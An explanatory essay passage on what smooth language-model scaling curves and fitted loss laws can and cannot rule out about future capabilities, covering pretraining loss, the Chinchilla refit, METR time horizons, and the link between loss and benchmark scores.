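# What smooth scaling curves can and cannot rule out about future AI capabilities

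## Scaling curves and the forecasts drawn from them

A scaling curve is a graph of how an AI system's performance changes as its developers put more resources into training it. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, the best-known curves are very smooth. As computing power grows, the average error in predicting text falls by an amount that developers can estimate beforehand. Researchers use the curves to plan training runs and to make forecasts, some of which concern what models will still be unable to do at a certain size or by a certain date. Evaluators rely on such forecasts when they judge how dangerous the next model could be, so they may misjudge the danger if the curves don't support the forecasts.

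### What loss measures

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The pretraining loss, or simply the loss, is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token on held-out text, which is text not used in training.

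Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token. The model sees "I" and gives some probability to "really", then sees "I really" and gives some probability to "like", and so on. Here are invented numbers for two models:

| Correct next token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln p | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln p |
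|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.00 | | 1.54 |

Model B has the lower loss, but all of its advantage comes from one word, and you can't see this from the average alone. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Model A's perplexity is about 7.4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as that of a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

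Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, derives the same quantity from data compression. A token with probability p takes at least −log₂ p bits to store. A text's minimum size is the sum of that figure over its tokens, and the loss is the average number of bits per token. The table uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. Model A needs about 8.6 bits for the three words and model B about 6.6. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, can treat training a predictor and training a compressor as the same activity.

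Loss figures are hard to compare across model families because they depend on the dataset and on how the text is split into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem as an objection to using loss to compare companies.

### Compute and the power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Pretraining Scaling in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Compute is appealing as a horizontal axis because it combines model size and quantity of data in one number.

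When researchers train a series of models in the same way and vary only the scale, the part of the loss above a floor falls roughly as a power law in compute, meaning that each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor also multiplies this excess loss by a fixed factor. The floor is called the irreducible loss, written E, and no amount of scale removes it because no model can predict every next word. For example, if a hypothetical family of models has a floor of 1.2 and a current loss of 2.2, and ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 0.8, then successive tenfold increases bring the loss to 2.0, 1.84 and 1.71. The excess forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Extending that line gives a forecast of the loss at larger scales, but the forecast depends on estimates of the floor and slope, which have errors.

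### Three graphs that are easy to confuse

In November 2026, alongside Pachocki's essay, OpenAI published a chart similar to the graph of loss against compute just described. It shows the losses of 13 OpenAI models on held-out code from the company's own codebase, but it plots them against calendar date, and Raschka wished for the same plot with training compute instead. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on OpenAI's chart has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The choice of axis matters because a company could produce such a bend just by starting to increase its compute faster, with no change in its curve of loss against compute. A better training recipe could also produce the bend, by lowering the whole curve.

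Another kind of graph plots scores on a downstream task, which is a test of what a model can do, such as answering questions or writing code, against compute or loss. These scores usually run from 0 to 100 percent, so they cannot follow a power law forever. Some stay near zero over a long range of model sizes before they rise. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

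The capability score also depends on post-training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

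Scores of this sort come from a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each one is by comparing the results of models that took several of them, then gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. An ECI score is abstract, but Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which shows the expected score on that benchmark for a model with a given ECI.

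An index such as ECI lets researchers plot ability against loss across quite different models. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) did this for 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. It predicted each model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model as pretraining leaves it), corrected for differences in tokens. Together, these accounted for 90 percent of the variation in ECI. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), so in these data release date predicted differences in ECI that loss did not.

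The last kind of graph plots the best score so far against the calendar date, with no measure of scale. The best-known example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes the range of tasks. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours. Models do well on the short tasks and badly on the long ones. METR fits a curve to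 each model's successes and failures and uses it to find the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent.

In a note from METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace at a given success rate, and warns readers against treating the figures as precise. The name misleads people, because a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

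Rein estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months over the five or six years to September 2025, growing a little over threefold a year. After METR revised its task set in early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year. Whichever figure is right, the date on the horizontal axis is only a proxy for compute, data, algorithms, post-training and money, so the trend will continue only if their combined effect does.

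### Two forecasts of what models would not do

A negative forecast is a claim that a capability will not appear by a given scale or date. A forecaster can make one without claiming that the capability is impossible. For decisions, ruling out a capability means reducing its estimated probability below a stated threshold under stated conditions.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced a dataset of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The language models they tested got between 3.0 and 6.9 percent right, while a student who did not like mathematics got 40 percent right on a small sample. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent, which they called "impractical".

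GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 5.4 percent in a version with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9 percent in one with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining another 33 points to reach about 40 percent would take 26 more tenfold increases, for a model with about 10³⁵ parameters.

About fifteen months later, a model passed 40 percent. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva wrote out its working and scored 33.6 percent with one answer per problem. It scored 50.3 percent when the researchers drew 64 answers per problem and kept the most common one. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4 percent by the same method with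 256 answers.

Before the extra training, PaLM scored 8.8 percent. Extending the line through the two GPT-2 models to PaLM's size gives about 10 percent. The comparison is rough, since the training data and prompts differed, but the extrapolation from size alone was not far off. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly qualified their forecast, writing that large gains at a practical cost would need new algorithms. Without that condition, the 10³⁵ figure implies a much stronger forecast than the one they made.

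When METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then forecast how far OpenAI might get in the next six months. METR resampled its data many times, estimated the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models from each sample, and extrapolated that growth forward. It also moved the starting point earlier, because OpenAI could have had equally capable models internally before the release. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. It thought most other extrapolation methods would give less than 20 hours.

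From this METR argued that models on the trend would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert engineer over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. It concluded that such models were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to get and hold the resources to run independently of people. The 97.5 percent figure assumes steady growth, and METR said outright that it could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. A forecast like this is also not simple to check afterwards. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) records that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated two months before the forecast date.

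Proposals to slow AI development can also contain implicit negative forecasts. Pachocki wants companies to share loss figures as a basis for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Such a limit protects people only if models that have not crossed it lack the abilities it is meant to hold back.

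### The inference in four premises

The step from a smooth curve to a negative forecast is usually quick and informal. Written out in full, for a capability that today's models lack and a target scale or date, it looks like this:

1. Loss will keep following the fitted curve up to the target.
2. Performance on the task follows a known function of loss.
3. Neither curve has a break between the last data point and the target, a break being a point after which the function fitted to the earlier part no longer holds.
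4. Nothing missing from the horizontal axis will raise ability enough to matter.

Therefore the capability will not appear by that point.

Premises 1 and 3 overlap, since a loss curve that breaks has stopped following the fit, but it is useful to separate them because they describe different errors. A forecaster can choose the right kind of curve but get its slope or floor slightly wrong, so the error grows gradually as the forecast extends further. Or the curve can fit the whole observed range extremely well and then stop applying.

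Both of the real forecasts extend a task score directly, without first predicting loss. Hendrycks and colleagues extended a score against model size, and METR extended one against time. This merges the first two premises into a single assumption that the score will stay on its own curve. It saves a step, but the forecasts lose any support they could have drawn from the regularity of the loss curve.

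Premise 4 requires different things depending on the axis. If the axis is parameters, as in the MATH forecast, the premise covers training data, prompting, post-training and the number of answers drawn per problem, and Minerva's score came largely from these factors. If the axis is compute, it already includes the quantity of pretraining data but not its quality. If the axis is calendar time, it already includes all these factors at their past rates of growth, so the premise excludes only a change in those rates, which is the exception METR wrote into its forecast. Lorica reports two worries from Anthropic about a limit on loss, both of which fall under the same premise: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

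The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. A forecaster who gives each premise a probability of 90 percent, and treats them as independent, should give all four together a probability of about 66 percent. In the other 34 percent of cases, at least one premise is false, and the forecaster needs some other reason to think that the capability will not appear. That 34 percent is not the probability that the capability will appear, because a premise can be false without the capability appearing, for instance if loss stops falling sooner than expected.

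## How far a fitted loss curve can be extended

The first premise was that loss will keep following the fitted curve up to the target. How safe that is depends on the curve and on how tightly the data fix it. For language models, most forecasters start from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made standard:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

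N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and the other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, and α determines how quickly. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of this term. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data and works the same way. Because the terms are added together, enlarging only the model eventually brings the loss close to E plus the data term, and adding more parameters then barely reduces it.

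To estimate the constants, researchers train a few hundred models with different combinations of N and D, record the final losses, and look for the constants that bring the formula closest to those losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared logarithms of the loss, so that a 1 percent error counts the same whether the loss is high or low. They scored the errors with the Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which stops a few odd runs from dominating the fit. The best constants can't be calculated directly, so a computer starts from a guess and adjusts them to lower the penalty until it finds no further improvement. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so the standard procedure repeats it from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result.

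A developer with a fixed compute budget, C ≈ 6ND, can use the formula to decide how to split it between model size and data. At the best split, a 1 percent increase in N lowers the loss as much as a 1 percent increase in D, since otherwise the developer could lower the loss by shifting compute from one to the other. The best N therefore grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the loss above E falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). This is the power law in compute from the previous section. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts γ at about 0.154 for Hoffmann's constants, so ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above E.

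### Two laws and a replication

Two years before Hoffmann's paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted power laws with no floor. Its models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. It concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with N growing as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 155 times larger and 6.5 times the data, while Hoffmann's gives about 32 times as much of each. Developers who followed the earlier rule trained their models on too little text.

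According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Porian and colleagues in 2024 traced the disagreement to three choices of method: whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, how long to warm up the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and whether to retune the training settings at each scale. These choices matter most in small models, and errors at the small end of a fitted line tilt the whole line. In Lourie and colleagues' own experiments, tuning mattered more. How they counted parameters made little difference, but they could not fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Kaplan's team arrived at a misleading rule even though its curves were smooth over many orders of magnitude.

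Kaplan and colleagues expected their power laws to break down eventually. Loss must level off at some point, and two of their laws would come to contradict each other, because the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this contradiction would appear at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 8.6 × 10²³ operations), give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

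Hoffmann's formula has a floor, but the first published constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit, which was one of three methods in the original paper. They did not have the data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. After setting aside five outliers, they got different constants. The last three rows of this table put both sets of constants into the formula:

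| | Hoffmann's fit | Besiroglu's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Growth of best model size, a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Loss at 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens | 1.75 | 1.85 |

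The first of those three model sizes is well within the range of the original runs, and the fits agree there to the second decimal place. The second is about the size of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, and the fits differ there by 0.05. At 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the difference is 0.10, and Hoffmann's constants give a loss of 1.75, which no model could reach at any scale according to the refit.

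Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the data with repeats and refitting the curve to each sample. They got a standard error of 0.018, which makes the 80 percent interval about fifty times wider than the published one. An interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would have required around 600,000 training runs. One of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors later explained that the team had averaged the penalty over runs instead of summing it. This made the values so small that the fitting program stopped early, both in the main fit and in every bootstrap sample, so the constants barely moved from their starting values.

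In a separate check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) got an interval about 0.045 wide. The main recommendation held up in both checks. The refit is consistent with growing model and data equally, and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Hoffmann's other two methods and the way the team trained Chinchilla. The faulty constants had implied about 70. A forecaster who copied those constants would still have had the wrong floor and slope, with an interval that suggested near certainty.

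### Forecasts that came true

Some forecasts of loss have nevertheless been very good. The best known is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from the run, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code "with high accuracy".

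OpenAI's prediction is the longest successful extrapolation of a language model's loss that a developer has reported, and it was made before the result was known. But it was tested on a single run, and OpenAI gave no error figure or uncertainty interval. The smaller models used for the fit also covered an unusually wide range of compute. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, the chart covers about ten orders of magnitude, so the smaller models spanned about six and the forecast covered the other four.

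Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registered a forecast of the final loss of its largest Delphi model (25 billion parameters) before training it. Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026) reports that the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports similar accuracy for models of particle-physics data. Its scaling law predicted the losses of five later models within 0.66 percent, at up to 113 times the largest compute used in the fit.

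Percentages like these make the errors look smaller than they are, because most of the total loss is the floor. For a model like Chinchilla, the refit gives a total loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is above the floor. An error of 0.2 percent of the total is 2.5 percent of the part above the floor, which is still excellent, but an error of 1 percent would be about 12 percent of that part.

Other tests have had worse results, some on the same data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the Delphi models' loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The law relating compute to this loss became inaccurate once the fit left out enough of the larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) ran a similar test on Hoffmann's original runs. The formula describes the full set well, but when fitted only to the runs with less compute, it predicted the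 others badly, and the errors grew with the gap in compute.

### What an interval covers

A published interval may not show a forecaster how wrong the curve could be. A confidence interval for a parameter is a range for one constant, such as α or a, assuming the formula is right. The interval that Hoffmann and colleagues got wrong was of this kind. A prediction interval is a range for an outcome, such as the final loss of a planned run. It has to combine the uncertainty in all the constants with the scatter between runs that differ only in their random starting values or the order of their data. Researchers can also check prediction intervals against later runs, because about nine in ten 90 percent intervals should contain the measured loss.

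Both intervals are usually calculated assuming that the formula is correct. Uncertainty about functional form is doubt about that assumption, for instance about whether the curve has a floor. More training runs at the same sizes will narrow a confidence interval, but they may not show which formula is correct, since rival formulas can agree closely over the whole range the runs cover.

When papers on scaling laws publish an interval at all, it is usually the confidence interval. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, note that most methods produce a single curve with no measure of uncertainty. Even a correct confidence interval can mislead a forecaster, because small errors in the fitted constants matter more the further the curve is extended. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the effect of an error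 in the exponent increases with the logarithm of the distance from the data. If the exponent γ is off by 0.01, the excess loss is off by about 2 percent after a tenfold extension and about 10 percent after a ten-thousandfold one. An error in the floor is worse, because at large scales it shifts the forecast by the same amount.

An invented example shows how much the choice of formula can matter. Suppose the loss of a family of models really follows 2 + x^(−0.2), where x is compute in some unit, and researchers have data from x = 1 to x = 100. A pure power law can pass through the same two endpoints, and so can a curve with a floor of 1.8.

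| Compute, x | 2 + x^(−0.2) | 1.8 + 1.2x^(−0.151) | 3x^(−0.0486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.68 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 2.16 | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.06 | 1.95 | 1.53 |

The pure power law is only 0.05 above the true curve at x = 10, in the middle of the data, but 0.53 below it at x = 1,000,000. Careful researchers could probably rule it out, since repeated runs at x = 10 would reveal the gap. The curve with the floor of 1.8 is harder to rule out because it differs from the true curve by less than 0.02 at x = 10. At x = 1,000,000 it is off by 0.11, so knowing that there is a floor doesn't help much unless the data also show where it is.

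The exponent of the pure power law in this example, 0.0486, is almost the same as the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* found that nearly all studies that leave out the floor get an exponent of about 0.05. Hoffmann's constants, which include a floor, give an exponent about three times as large.

### How much the floor matters in practice

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a real case like this example. It fits curves to the five smallest models in Pythia, a public series of language models. Those five have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Including a floor cut the average error on the larger models from about 22 percent to 6 percent for one version of the training data, and from 22 to 10 percent for another. Those errors are still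 large for an extension of less than tenfold in model size, and much larger than the Delphi forecast's error.

Lourie and colleagues repeated the same estimate on independent samples of small training runs. The fitted curves agreed near the data but spread out beyond it because the estimates of the floor varied widely. They argue that nobody can estimate a floor reliably until the curve has started to flatten. The problem also affected their comparison of two ways of arranging a model's layers. When they used a separate floor for each design, the one that did worse in their tests appeared to overtake the other at untested scales. This crossover disappeared when they used the same floor for both.

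The spread is largest for forecasts of when loss will reach a given level. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including Delphi's, and fitted Hoffmann's formula to each by the usual procedure. They then looked for other constants that fitted the data at least as well, and compared the resulting curves at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Reaching the same loss took between 14 and 146 times as much compute under the most pessimistic curve as under the most optimistic.

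Some of this spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had penalties 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible. Better searching would not remove all of it, because on synthetic data Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit but implied compute requirements that differed 75-fold.

These ratios are so large because the curves are nearly flat there, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the table above, the curve with the floor of 1.8 reaches a loss of 2.10 at about x = 10,000 and the true curve reaches it at x = 100,000, although their losses at x = 10,000 differ by only 0.06. A fit can therefore predict the loss at a given scale well but predict the compute needed to reach a given loss very poorly. Negative forecasts often depend on the compute prediction.

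When a forecast is meant to rule something out, the direction of the error also matters. Omitting the floor overestimates progress, which is a fairly safe mistake. Setting the floor too high is riskier, because the forecast then predicts that loss will stall and may rule out levels that later models reach.

It is often hard to tell how a team arrived at its curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, found that studies vary widely in their formulas, penalties, search methods and starting points, and frequently fail to report them. According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey also found that many laws were hard to reproduce and that laws from models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues dispute the point about small models, because they found laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters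 after much more thorough tuning. Researchers are also still proposing new formulas. *Skaling* (2026) tests one of them against Hoffmann's, using the same search method for both so that any difference in accuracy comes from the formula.

### Forecasts with a distribution attached

Bayesian methods avoid choosing a single formula. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the curves that might occur, and update it on the observed points. This gives a distribution over future values, and therefore a prediction interval. Lee and colleagues built their prior by generating artificial curves that fall steadily, fall in several stages with breaks between them, or fall, rise and fall again. They trained a neural network to predict the distribution of the rest of each curve from its beginning, then applied it to real scaling data. Its predictions and uncertainty estimates were better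 than those of the single-curve methods and the older Bayesian methods they compared it with.

This interval is an improvement because it includes some uncertainty about functional form, but it doesn't cover every possible source of error. Lee and colleagues arranged the training examples so that when the visible part of a curve ends on a downward slope, no further break follows. They explain that a future break is too hard to predict from the earlier points and that allowing for one would make the intervals excessively wide. This choice is sensible for planning a training run, but it means that an interval used to support a negative forecast already assumes premise 3, the absence of breaks.

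Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, tested a related method on the Marin Hero Run, a public training run for a model with about 535 billion parameters, while it was still in progress. They used TabPFN, a network that other researchers had trained on artificial tables of data. On 25 August 2026 they froze a forecast based on four smaller runs and the first 3.84 percent of the large one. On the 14 new measurements available a month later, the forecast's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official scaling law. The forecast's 90 percent interval contained all 14 measurements, while the official law did not include an interval.

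The 14 points came from one run, so they amount to much less than 14 independent tests, and they covered only the first 15 percent of training. TabPFN's accuracy also depended mostly on the early measurements. Without them, its average error was 0.079, worse than the official law's. A proper test of coverage needs many separate runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, ran a broader test and found 77.6 percent of the results inside an 80 percent band, but they predicted task accuracy instead of loss.

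### The forecast a loss curve supports

A fitted loss curve supports forecasts of loss over a limited range for models trained with the same recipe and data. The recipe includes the architecture, the training algorithm and the rules for adjusting settings as the model grows. All the Delphi models shared one recipe and data mixture, and OpenAI's smaller models used the same methodology as GPT-4. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* warns that changing the data or the training method can change the curve itself, and a good fit to the old runs is then little help.

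How far a fitted loss curve can be extended depends on the quality of the runs. Lourie and colleagues extended one about tenfold in model size from very small, thoroughly tuned models. With a carefully designed recipe, published results support extending a curve to one hundred to three hundred times the compute. The GPT-4 result went further and is encouraging, but it came without an error figure. A forecaster can partly guard against error by fitting the curve without the largest existing runs, checking how well it predicts them, and trusting it only over a similar distance.

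Within those limits, a loss curve can support a forecast that a model will not reach a given loss. Suppose a developer's curve predicts a loss of 2.00 at a hundred times its current compute, and similar forecasts in the past have been within 0.02. The developer can then reasonably say that the next run in the series will not reach 1.90 at that scale. The curve doesn't support the same forecast for a competitor with better data, or for the developer after it improves its training method. If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years, and the forecast will still apply then only if the training recipe hasn't changed.

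## Whether a given loss implies a given ability

A forecast that the next model will reach a loss of 2.00 can't be used to predict what that model will be able to do without knowing how abilities relate to loss. Premise 2 is that performance on a task follows a known function of loss. This requires both that such a function exists, so that models with the same loss do about equally well, and that forecasters know its shape at losses no model has reached yet. The evidence that the function exists is fairly good for models that share their training data and have had no post-training. A negative forecast also depends on knowing the function's shape in advance, which is much harder.

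### Predicting a score in two steps

Researchers who want to forecast a large model's score on a task usually first predict its loss from compute, or from model size and data, as in the previous section. They then plot existing models' scores against their losses and fit a second curve, which converts the predicted loss into a predicted score. They use loss as an intermediate step because early attempts to predict scores directly from size, data or compute often ran into noise, and many later studies found a steadier relationship with loss, according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

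The second curve usually has one of two shapes. The exponential form is

y = a·exp(cx) + b

where x is the loss, y is the score and the other letters are constants. For accuracy on a multiple-choice test, b is the score from guessing and c is negative, so the score stays near b while the loss is high and then climbs faster and faster as the loss falls. The exponential has no ceiling and eventually goes past 100 percent. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, levels off:

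y = b + h / (1 + exp(k(x − m)))

Here h is the height of the rise, m is the loss at its midpoint and k is its steepness.

When the loss is still well above m, the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as an exponential with a = h·exp(km). We can therefore estimate this product from weak models' scores, but not h and m separately, so those scores don't show how high the score will go. The following invented curves, for a test with four options per question, all have the same product.

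| Loss | Sigmoid rising to 100% | Sigmoid rising to 40% | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2.10 | 28.6% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| 2.00 | 45.2% | 34.7% | 52.6% |
| 1.90 | 79.8% | 39.0% | 229% (impossible) |

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 28 percent by about 1.4 points, so researchers whose best model has a loss of 2.10 could not tell these curves apart. If they happened to pick the sigmoid that levels off at 40 percent, they would conclude that no reduction in loss could bring the score to 50 percent.

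Errors also pass from one step to the next. If f is the function from loss to score, and the errors in the two steps are independent, then approximately

(error in score)² = (slope of f × error in loss)² + (error in f)²

Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. The sigmoid that rises to 100 percent has its midpoint at a loss of 1.95 and a steepness of 20, and at a loss of 2.00 its score changes by about 3 points for each 0.01 of loss. If a forecaster predicts a loss of 2.00 and is right to within 0.02, or 1 percent, the score could be anywhere from 40 to 52 percent. If the forecaster also knows the midpoint only to within 0.03, the range becomes 34 to 62.5 percent.

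Fitting the score directly to compute avoids passing errors from one step to the next. This has worked better than the two-step method on several popular benchmarks, for models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, a simple power law described how the logarithm of accuracy changed with compute. Extrapolating from a direct fit still requires assuming that the curve keeps the same shape beyond the data.

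### Evidence that equal loss means equal ability

Several groups have found that models with the same loss tend to get the same scores, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. Lourie and colleagues, who are mostly critical of such forecasts, accept this and cite Xia and colleagues (2023) and Gadre and colleagues (2024), among others. Xia's group studied models at many points during training. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, loss strongly predicted the score whatever the model's size, so a small model trained for longer could match a large one stopped early. Loss also predicted the models' behaviour better than size or compute did.

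Gadre's group tried both steps of the method together. It trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets and fitted an exponential function relating error rate to loss. It then predicted the average error rate of two larger runs over a set of tasks, using experiments that took 20 times less compute. An average is easier to predict than the error rate on any single task because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel.

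Meta made a longer forecast for Llama 3, a model family it released in 2024. It predicted the average negative log probability of the benchmark's correct answers, rather than general pretraining loss, and converted this into accuracy with a sigmoid. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast covered about four orders of magnitude in compute and slightly underestimated the largest model's score. But Meta fit the sigmoid using both small experimental models and its older Llama 2 models, which were much stronger than the small ones. It therefore had points from the upper part of the curve, which someone forecasting a new ability does not have.

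Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim of this kind. As Lourie and colleagues describe it in *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with the same pretraining data and equal loss will have equal abilities, even if they differ in scale, architecture, training settings or the way they split text into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes this, which lets it treat a design with lower loss as a better design. Its own results are therefore not further evidence for the claim.

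If a developer trains a second model on the same data to the same loss, it can expect about the same scores as before. For a loss below that of any existing model, there is no earlier model to compare with, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the matching capabilities can be hard to know in advance. Developers also rarely keep the data fixed outside of experiments. Raschka expects some of the coming gains in pretraining to come from work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix, and each such change could alter the relationship between loss and score.

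### Tasks whose scores do not follow the loss

Lourie and colleagues went back to the results of Gadre's group and looked at its 46 tasks one at a time. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential above. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, did. They sorted all the tasks into six categories:

| Category | What happens to the score as loss falls |
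|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along the fitted line |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with large scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear change |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then rises steeply, like a sigmoid |

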